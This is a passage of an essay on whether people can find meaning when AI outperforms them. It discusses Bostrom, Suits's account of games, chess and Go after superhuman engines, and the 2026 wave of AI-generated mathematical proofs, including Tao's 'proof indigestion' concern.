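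These cases refute the second premise as it stands, but they may not fill a life. The hospital visit to her brother that Wolf describes takes an hour. Someone who had spent forty hours a week nursing strangers would have to have a great many such ties to be needed as much as before. People without close family, friends or faith would have the fewest such ties.

### Criticisms of *Deep Utopia*

Hammerton thinks Bostrom leaves two important questions open. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it. He also shows that people in a deep utopia could live meaningful lives on at least one plausible theory, but he doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. Hammerton suggests Bostrom could reply that his book wasn't meant to settle such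 technical questions, which is fair. One plausible theory is enough to cast doubt on the claim that such lives must lack meaning, but not enough to show that they would have it.

Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, he thinks weight-lifting contests would lose their excitement. If people knew for certain which religion was true and what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like doing their taxes. His point about sport seems right for spectators, but the lifter would still have to lift the weight, and people could agree not to look at the forecast. In religion, certainty would weaken blind faith more than it would weaken gratitude or the rituals that hold a community together.

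Alexander also complains that the book includes no stories set in a deep utopia, and isn't sure he could write one about people whose lives we would recognise as happy and meaningful. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since plenty of good lives have too little trouble in them to make a good story.

Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have zones where no machine would rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse. A dying climber might regret the choice and beg for help, so people would have to decide whether to allow zones with no way out. Alexander thinks that politics over such questions could itself be a source of meaning, and that Bostrom barely discusses it.

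The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds the scenario unlikely. He doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings, and he is more interested in what those beings would do. He also thinks Bostrom wrote for people like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". People in other times and places have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants.

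In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, Bostrom compares deep utopia to a "philosophical particle accelerator", which uses extreme conditions to reveal what our values consist of. This gives him an answer to the objection that the scenario is unlikely, because a thought experiment can reveal our values even if its conditions never arise.

Hanson's point about changing values is harder to answer, but it also weakens the case for dread, because future people may not mind being useless. In another review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and considers their example a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. If those cultures are right, people might outgrow the wish to be needed. Wolf could object that Sisyphus doesn't mind his situation either.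 But unlike Sisyphus, who loves something worthless, someone who has stopped needing a purpose may still love people and things that deserve it.

### Work and dignity in Catholic teaching

Dignity differs from meaning because people can have it without having done anything. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is, in the words of its title, about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date connects AI with the Church's long-standing teaching on labour. Lederman notes that Leo XIV has also warned of the threats AI poses to "human dignity, labor and justice".

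In an earlier encyclical on labour, *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II held that work has value first because a person does it, and only then because of what it produces. A machine that produced more would not take away that first kind of value. But he also thought that people fulfil themselves through work, so his teaching gives little support to the view that losing work is harmless as long as people have enough income to live on.

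People who aren't Catholic can accept part of this. A newborn baby or a dying patient may do nothing useful and still have as much dignity as anyone else. If so, Dorota doesn't become less valuable as a person when the AI system surpasses her, even if her life loses some of its meaning.

### People caught in the transition

Bostrom's replies address where people could find meaning, while Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is more concerned with whether people who soon lose their jobs could actually find it there. He responds to philosophers and economists who think the goods of work are also available in families, hobbies, clubs or civic life. Danaher goes further, arguing that these are often better sources of meaning because jobs tend to have rigid hierarchies and little freedom. Susskind has compared work to opium because it gives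 people a pleasant burst of purpose and distracts them from looking for meaning elsewhere.

Scripter accepts Susskind's view that the link between work and meaning depends on the society. But people who lose their jobs in the next few years will live in a society that is still organised around work. A job gives people a structured way to contribute, with colleagues and equipment that someone acting alone would struggle to replace. And where people treat a good job as a sign of success, those without one may come to see themselves as failures. Scripter calls meaning "embedded" because it depends on such surroundings.

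He also calls it "thick", because it builds up over a person's history. Suppose self-driving lorries replaced long-distance drivers almost overnight. A driver who has built his life around the road can't commit himself to pottery just by deciding to, even if a pottery class might be an excellent source of meaning for somebody else. Scripter draws on the philosopher Michael Cholbi's theory that people grieve because they have lost someone around whom they had built part of their identity, and he thinks people can grieve for a career in the same way.

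This account convincingly explains why a good substitute may not feel like one. It applies less to people who never identified with their jobs, and Scripter accepts that some workers will adapt fairly easily. Most of the retirees in Wang's study did, although many had expected to stop working and society approved. An irreplaceable loss also doesn't always leave someone worse off in the end. A widower may be happy in a second marriage and still miss his first wife. Lederman similarly thinks a future without work could be much better overall, even if we had good reason to grieve for what we had lost.

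People who grow up without expecting to work may have nothing to grieve for. The harm Scripter describes therefore depends heavily on how fast automation happens. If it took thirty years to replace lorry drivers, most current drivers could finish their careers, and few young people would build their lives around the trade. Hundreds of thousands of drivers might have to start again in middle age if it took only three years.

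## Games, contests and chosen difficulty

Even if nobody needs their work, people could still take on difficult activities for their own sake. Bernard Suits worked out a version of this proposal in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and Bostrom's artificial purposes are a later one. Chess and Go are a partial test of this idea, because people still play both although machines have been stronger for years.

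### What it is to play a game

Suits's short definition, quoted by The Marginalian (2026), is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. ("Lusory" comes from the Latin word for play.)

| Suits's term | What it means | In golf |
|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal | A result that people can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole |
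| Lusory means | The ways of reaching it that the rules allow | Hitting the ball with a club |
| Constitutive rules | Rules that forbid more efficient ways | Players may not carry the ball to the hole |
| Lusory attitude | Players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible | A golfer who carried the ball wouldn't be playing golf |

The lusory attitude separates games from careful work. A surgeon may turn down the quickest operation because it is risky for the patient. She would use a quicker method if it were safe, whereas a golfer has no use for a machine that puts the ball in the hole.

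Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, defends this definition against the game scholar Jesper Juul, who objects that a race could let runners take the most efficient route by cutting across the infield. Mitchell replies that this would be a different, shorter race, and that it would still forbid bicycles. He also recalls a talk in which Suits imagined a football team that loves labour-saving devices. The team eventually kills every opposing team so that it can score whenever it likes, and by then it is no longer playing football.

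### Why people in utopia would play

In Suits's utopia, machines read people's minds and supply whatever they want, so nobody has to do one thing to get another. People travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it. Then they want a challenge, and because the machines can remove every real obstacle, people have to choose artificial ones. Suits concludes that they would play games, and that this would be the ideal of existence.

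Some of these games would look like today's jobs. Someone who built their own house for the challenge, or did scientific research for its own sake, would be playing a game. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, calls such activities "games by default" and calls chess and football "games by design". Dorota's ten-year translation of the Polish novel is also a game by default if she does it for the challenge.

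Suits's argument makes a good case that challenge would have to come from games. It doesn't show that games would be the only thing worth doing, since people don't need an obstacle to enjoy a friend's company.

Suits also doubted that people would be content. Near the end of the book, the utopians begin to think that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. Then they ban the computers' houses and eventually forget that carpentry was ever a game. Mitchell reads this as a comment on how societies decide what counts as serious work, and admits that the chapter still puzzles him. Whatever Suits intended, the story illustrates a real difficulty for people who want to be needed. They can't satisfy that wish by choosing an obstacle unless they deceive themselves about why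 it is there.

### Danaher's virtual utopia

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He worries more about automation outside work, where machines can block achievement, manipulate people and make them passive. He considers two responses. In the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to stay useful. In the virtual utopia, they stop competing with machines and live for games and other worlds of their own making.

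Danaher prefers the virtual utopia to the cyborg one. According to Pitts's review of the book, *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher thinks cyborgs would probably keep working under bad conditions and depend even more on machines, without becoming much better off in the near future. A world of games, by contrast, would let people exercise skill and choose among many ways of living.

In Danaher's virtual utopia, as *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023) describes it, people know that neither survival nor any great contribution to knowledge, morality or art depends on what they do. It requires no headsets or other particular technology, so a village football league would qualify. Cea and colleagues complain that this makes the virtual utopia hard to distinguish from ordinary leisure or from Suits's utopia. That is a fair criticism of its originality,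 but the similarity also means that people could try the proposal without waiting for new technology.

Their other objections are that the virtual utopia would damage the environment, make relationships depend on technology and cut people off from nature. These apply mainly to life inside computer simulations, as does Pitts's complaint that Danaher doesn't explain how to stop the owners of such simulations from exploiting the people in them.

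In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (Carroll, 2020), Danaher said that games can provide mastery, social contribution, community and recognition, all of which people now get from jobs. His list overlaps with Jahoda's latent benefits of work but leaves out time structure, which most games don't provide. A team that expects its players at training provides more of this structure than a phone game does.

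### Whether the stakes are too small

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that games provide the feeling of meaning without the real thing. A warehouse manager finds meaning in logistics because real lorries have to arrive and other people's livelihoods depend on the work. A perfect simulation of the warehouse would feel the same, but nobody would go without anything if the manager failed.

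Danaher, in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, points to sports stars and actors, who spend their careers within invented rules or stories. Hardly anyone thinks their lives are meaningless. They develop great skill, and their performances can be beautiful and give audiences pleasure. But these examples are persuasive partly because stars have large audiences, while a weak amateur chess player gives pleasure to few people besides the opponent.

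The objection is therefore strong if it is about contribution but much weaker if it is about purpose. Managing the simulated warehouse could organise someone's days and years as well as managing the real one, but it would do little for anyone else. The essay also goes too far when it denies that games involve real obligations, since a goalkeeper who doesn't turn up lets down ten teammates.

Another complaint is that games waste time. *Welcome to the achievement machine* (2017), a book chapter on video games, suggests that people who call games pointless may mean that players could be doing something more worthwhile, such as reading or taking part in civic life. This complaint would be somewhat weaker if machines did most useful work, because other people would lose less when someone spent an afternoon playing. It would still apply to someone who played all afternoon while a lonely brother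 waited for a visit.

Danaher takes seriously the worry that life could seem absurd if people could rewrite all its rules whenever they liked. He answers that people would still have bodies and moral duties, which they can't rewrite. Carroll adds that football fans know people made up the rules and care passionately anyway. Players also discover things about a game that its inventors didn't foresee. Danaher gives the example of football's ban on goalkeepers picking up a teammate's pass, which the authorities introduced to make matches more interesting.

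### Contests with few winners

Danaher concedes that the top places in any game would stay scarce. Keynes thought that people's wish to stand above their neighbours had no limit. People who lived for contests might find that wish even harder to satisfy than people who lived for money.

Matching players with others of similar strength makes losing easier to bear. Chess does this with the Elo rating system, which predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

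expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Against an equal, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. Suppose a woman rated 1,000 trains for a year and reaches 1,400. Against her old opponents, still rated 1,000, D is now −400 and her expected score is about 0.91. But if her chess site pairs her with other players rated 1,400, her expected score is 0.5 again.

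Matching players by skill keeps beginners from losing all the time, but it also means that players who improve win more often only for a while. Everyone who enjoys getting better can do so, at least until age or the limits of their talent stop them, but people who want to be better than most others can't all succeed.

Inventing more games would help a little by creating more champions, but a title brings recognition only if other people care about it, and nobody can follow a thousand games. The freedom to leave a contest is probably a more useful protection. Danaher expects inequality to matter less to people who don't have to work to survive, and someone with a secure income could give up a losing contest more easily than an employee can give up a bad job.

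### Chess since Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone now plays better than anyone alive. Many people still play chess, which suggests that finding the best possible moves isn't their main reason for playing. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* drove much of the growth, so the figure isn't evidence that strong programs make chess more popular, but they clearly haven't destroyed it.

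Chess audiences still prefer to watch people. Championships between chess programs are played at a higher standard than any human event but attract far fewer viewers. Broadcasters use programs to show who is winning, which helps amateurs follow a grandmaster's game. Chess has kept the suspense that Scott Alexander feared sport would lose, because a program can calculate the best move but can't predict whether a tired player will find it.

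Chess is also evidence against the philosopher Christopher Yorke's argument that utopians would tire of games of pure skill because they would have endless time to study them. Danaher replies on Philosophical Disquisitions that a machine's solution to a game may be beyond human understanding, and that people could always move on to another game. Decades of experience with superhuman chess programs support him, but they are weak evidence about people who might live for thousands of years.

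Strong programs have changed professional play, however. Grandmasters prepare by memorising long sequences of opening moves that they have checked by computer. The Freestyle Chess Grand Slam, a professional tour that began in 2025 with Magnus Carlsen as its best-known player, shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes most of that preparation useless. Like football's rule about goalkeepers, this shows that when a new method makes a game worse, players can forbid the method or change the game.

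Enforcing such a ban is harder, because a phone now makes cheating very easy. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation later banned him for six years. In 2020 the Korean Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year because she had used AI in an online match. Suits would say that a cheat recognises the goal of the game but not its rules.

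Astral Codex Ten suggests that fair sport in the far future might need "some kind of Luddite surveillance state". Chess already has a mild version, in which organisers scan players for electronics and sometimes delay broadcasts so that viewers can't send them moves in time. Chess websites also compare players' moves with those of programs. People who want to keep a contest human may have to accept being watched, and being suspected even when they play honestly.

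### Go since AlphaGo

Machines overtook the best human players later and more suddenly in Go. In the second game of the 2016 match between Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the program played a move that almost no commentators thought a human would play. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying. He later called the program creative. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

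Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Once the programs had arrived, players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good ones.

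Because a program was the judge, players could score well by copying programs. This is a minor flaw, since moves that help programs beat everyone are probably good. But the study compares different periods, so other changes in how professionals trained could have affected the results. It also measures only how well people played, not whether they enjoyed it or found it more worthwhile.

*Top Players Make Good Use of AI* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) reports a lecture in which Lee said that AI had widened the gap between Go players because the strongest made the best use of it. In *AI Advances since AlphaGo*, Jang (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Shin Jinseo, whom many consider the best player today, are as far apart as earth and heaven. Lee took this as evidence that people who understand AI better improve faster.

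Contests between people and machines continue too. *Ten Years after AlphaGo* (Jeong, 2026) describes a Korean event, organised by a textbook publisher and a newspaper, in which people played against AI again. A Go grandmaster has also won a series against an advanced engine, the first person to do so according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Weaker Go players often start with extra stones on the board, so such a win is a sign of equal strength only if neither side had this advantage.

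### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee's career is the best-known evidence that machines can spoil a game for a player. He retired in 2019, and told the New York Times in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy Go after losing to AI. Yeon (2026), in *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, reports that AI had changed what it meant to be a professional. Lee had previously taken for granted that he was helping to develop Go technique and show the way forward.

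This suggests that Lee lost more than his rank. The best professionals used to know the most about how to play Go well, and everyone else studied their games. Finding out how to play well was also a kind of research, and other players wanted the results. Now they can consult a program. After AlphaGo, Lee could still compete with other people, but he had much less to contribute to this research.

Lee is only one player, and AI may not have been his only reason to retire, because he had been in a dispute with the professional players' association since 2016. Many of his rivals kept playing. Shin Jinseo was still a teenager when AlphaGo won, so he could build his career around the new programs, while Lee had already built his around being a pioneer. Lee's case fits Scripter's view that people who formed their identity before a change suffer most from it.

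Lee Sedol now teaches at UNIST, a Korean science university, and has designed board games. The Korea Daily's *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026) describes his new role on a variety show, where he tries ordinary work. A famous champion gets more offers like these than most people who lose a career.

### Nobody needed the result

Chess and Go take years to learn, reward concentration and bring people together, as do many other activities that machines now do better. Both games have survived, which is good evidence that people can keep enjoying a skill, and spend years improving it, when a machine is far better at it.

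Nobody outside the game ever needed a chess result. A club that wants to know which member is the best player has to let them play, even if a program plays better than all of them. Medical interpreting is different because the hospital needs to know where a patient's pain is, and it can use whichever interpreter, human or machine, is more accurate. If it kept a less accurate human interpreter so that she had something to do, the patient would be worse off.

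Most people who play chess also work, study or draw a pension, so their example doesn't show that games could replace work as the centre of most people's lives. Even if games could, they would replace only part of what work provides. Dorota could enter a translation contest that banned AI, which would give her a deadline, rivals and judges who cared how well she had done. She might work harder for it than she ever had for the hospital, but winning wouldn't help the patients.

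## Mathematics in 2026: proofs faster than people can absorb them

In 2026 AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. Mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI doing a profession's central task. Unlike chess players, who can start a new game however often a program wins, mathematicians can't reopen a problem once someone has solved it, and people who aren't working on the problem often want the answer.

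### A year of solved problems

On 24 July Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the highest prize in mathematics), told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Days earlier, an Anthropic model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet, according to Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*.

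| 2026 | Result | Company whose AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| July | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when systems of polynomials can be reversed | Anthropic |
| Summer | Ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI |
| September | The equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | OpenAI |
| October | The local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI |
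| November | The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spread out | Anthropic |
| November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| December | A counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces | Anthropic |

The ten summer results prompted the economics writer Noah Smith to write *The end of the age of heroes* on his blog, Noahpinion. In a November 2026 post named after VP ≠ VNP, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in his field "for now". The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported the December result. The pace surprised even people who followed the subject closely. In August Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week before, and three months later there was a proof.

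OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts in October, grouped into 372 families of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), which examines some of these manuscripts, calls most of them unreadable. By mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn at least three because of errors and corrected twelve more.

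Companies choose which successes to announce and seldom reveal how many attempts failed or what they cost, so a list of famous results is a poor guide to what AI can do with an ordinary research problem. The First Proof project tests this under controlled conditions, and Tao (2026) summarises its second round in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Mathematicians from many fields contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had found but never posted online. Four AI systems, built on models available to the public in late May, then tried to solve them, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

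The seven successes are a total across systems, so any single system may not have solved all seven. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, also objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for the project, and that some of their money went into research grants for the referees who judged their products. That is a good reason to repeat the test with other funding, but the systems could not have looked up solutions that nobody had published, regardless of who paid.

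Weinreich describes a smaller but in some ways more unsettling experiment. Ronnie Cheng had finished a specialised paper of the kind that makes up most mathematical research. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus, which had no access to the paper. Danus solved it with an equivalent proof.

### Five stages from a proof to a theory

In an essay that grew out of his Philadelphia lecture, Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and to work out what mathematicians want from a solved problem. He starts with the simplest goal, solving as many problems as possible, and adds to it each time he finds it inadequate.

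Most mathematicians with a public email address already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures. Nearly all are wrong, so someone has to verify them. But even a verified proof may be understood by nobody, including the person who asked an AI system for it. People have submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and some said they weren't qualified to check them. So someone also has to explain the proof. Other mathematicians then have to accept and value it, which means using its ideas in their own work. Finally, they work the result into the standard theory of the subject, where it gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and a place in the textbooks. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and the most valuable.

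AI has so far sped up generating and verifying proofs more than the later stages, so a backlog builds up there. Suppose AI systems prove 100 theorems a month, computers verify them all, and mathematicians can fully absorb ten. After a year, there would be 1,080 theorems that people know are true but hardly anyone understands. Tao calls this "proof indigestion".

Tao explains the danger with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For centuries, the number of hard problems mathematicians solved was a fair measure of how well the subject was doing, because solving one usually meant inventing a technique that students then learned and other people applied elsewhere. An AI company can now aim for solutions and get them without these other benefits. Tao thinks AI makes this failure especially likely because it is trained to produce output that looks satisfactory,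 and because its makers profit from achievements they can advertise.

AI could write the explanations too, and Tao expects it to improve at this, but he warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. When people write up a difficult argument, the parts they struggled with tend to leave traces, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. If AI polishes the routine and difficult steps until they look equally easy, readers may get through the text comfortably and learn little from it. Tao's evidence is his own experience. As a young man he filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. But Tao was an exceptionally determined reader, and others may have given up, so we can't conclude that hard texts are better for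 most people.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to the first person to prove something and more to those who explain, referee and organise what others have proved. Weinreich doubts that checking large numbers of machine-written papers will ever seem prestigious, and expects companies to offer to automate that too. What happened after the Jacobian conjecture was disproved supports this doubt. Tao posted an account of where the counterexample came from, meant to show what a person could add, but disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI system. Weinreich compares people in this position to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, without understanding either.

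This comparison is a little unfair to Tao. Unlike a novice or most readers of his post, he could judge whether the AI's account was any good.

### How far mathematicians understand the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard formula's estimate. For example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below N never grows much faster than the square root of N.

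On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. He did not release a readable proof because, he said, he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and a written version would run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a few days later that the page count was a joke. The true figure was about 60,000.

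Verification took a day and involved no journal. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how volunteers rebuilt the proof on their own computers and checked it with several independently written programs. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its public library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the result.

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the value Lean gave the zeta function at s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Nobody had chosen that value, and if it had happened to be zero, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians had found and fixed this problem long before Alpöge's proof, which is one reason they could trust the result so quickly.

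Understanding has come more slowly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems within two days of the announcement. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. At about that time, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

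On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version about 150 times shorter. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement and gives a full proof in ordinary mathematical writing, based on existing literature and without relying on Lean. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out one of the bounds it needs. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

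| Tao's stage | The Riemann proof in early December |
|---|---|
| Generate | Alpöge and Claude released it on 20 November |
| Verify | Volunteers and the Lean organisations did this within a day |
| Explain | Liu has written out a full proof, and other accounts still have gaps |
| Accept | Mathematicians accept that the theorem is true, but few have absorbed the argument |
| Work into the standard theory | Hardly begun |

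Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding it an "understanding debt". He is a forensic psychiatrist, not a mathematician, but he describes the practical problem well. The proof uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed its length. Until someone can explain why that length works, nobody knows how to use the idea on another problem. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration to produce a proof that people can read. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

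Mathematicians have come to understand the October proof of local smoothing faster. The conjecture is about waves that start spread around a ring or sphere and then focus near the centre, where they can briefly become very large. It limits how large they can be on average over a stretch of time. Within weeks, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) explained the argument to other specialists, related it to an older theorem and suggested why it succeeds where earlier methods stalled.

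The suggestion rests on simple algebra. When two waves of height a and b meet, the energy depends on (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if they cancel. Two waves of height 1 give 4 if they are in step and 0 if they are exactly out of step, while adding their squares separately gives 2 either way. Earlier methods passed information about the middle term through a long series of inequalities, each of which could lose some of it. OpenAI's proof keeps the term inside a quantity that stays constant as the wave evolves. Wang offers this only as one possible reason the method succeeded, but other specialists can already try to use the idea.

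Wang could work from a written proof that OpenAI had published, whereas the first people to study the Riemann proof had only code and a short note. That probably explains part of the difference, along with the enormous range of number theory that the Riemann proof uses. So the delay between a machine's proof and human understanding depends partly on what people choose to release.

### What mathematics is for

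Mathematicians had begun to organise before the autumn results. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics appeared in June, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its twenty-three recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, making papers easier to review, and taking care to credit the people whose ideas are used. People who disagree about the purpose of mathematics can still follow these rules of conduct.

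On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its result on fluid flow, 25 Fields medallists published a sharper statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao signed it, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. By late September about 8,000 people had endorsed the statement.

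Tao argues that a machine could do harm by supplying a correct answer early, because this can remove mathematicians' reason to try the problem. They pose problems because trying to solve them has tended to produce new mathematics, and they mostly don't need the answers.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, gives a good example of what people gain from trying. At about 11 he set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which in its simplest case says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third. He recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he looked at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those gaps differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn always differ by 6. He found that the same process gives a constant 24 for fourth powers and 1 × 2 × … × n for nth powers. He got nowhere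 with the theorem, but when he met this topic in lessons years later, he understood it far better than he would have otherwise.

Gowers nonetheless refused to sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want understanding, and solve problems to get it, to those who mainly want to solve problems, and seek understanding because it helps. He is closer to the problem-solvers, and he didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that their temperament was wrong. OpenAI has given Gowers early and free access to models but has never paid him.

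His objection seems to describe mathematicians accurately, and it makes their situation look worse than the medallists' statement does. People who mainly want to understand can benefit from a machine that finds proofs, but those who live for solving problems lose the chance to solve them, even if every result comes with a perfect explanation.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) agrees with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics but is more hopeful. His example comes from the nineteenth century, when Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of equations to explain which ones such formulas can solve, and why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's argument, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Even if machines supply proofs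 like Abel's, people might still develop explanations like Galois's.

That depends on how long AI remains weak at inventing concepts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted at the Philadelphia congress that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including forming conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young mathematicians. That may be a reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true, and the autumn's results make the prediction harder to dismiss.

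In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that mathematics is valuable because of understanding. But he expects what counts as understanding to change, as it has before. Mathematicians already use theorems they have never fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can wholly absorb. Nguyen thinks a theorem that a machine has proved and checked is one more tool to build on. He compares losing problem-solving skill to losing the old skill of finding longitude at sea, which nobody misses now that satellites do it.

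In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is special because someone who doubts it can, in principle, work through it without trusting anyone. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it is relying on testimony, much as a passenger relies on a pilot.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians rely on testimony all the time. But different people understood different parts of the classification, so a doubter could find someone to ask. When Alpöge released his proof, nobody could have answered questions about much of it. Longitude isn't a close comparison either, because sailors wanted to know where they were, while many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true.

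M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, has a different objection. He agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. The medallists blamed companies for pursuing a target that their own profession had set, and didn't propose changing it.

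### Who gets the credit

The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people. AI companies haven't followed it. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic has named Claude as an author. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch about mathematics and AI, ran an article on 24 November about what authorship means in the age of AI.

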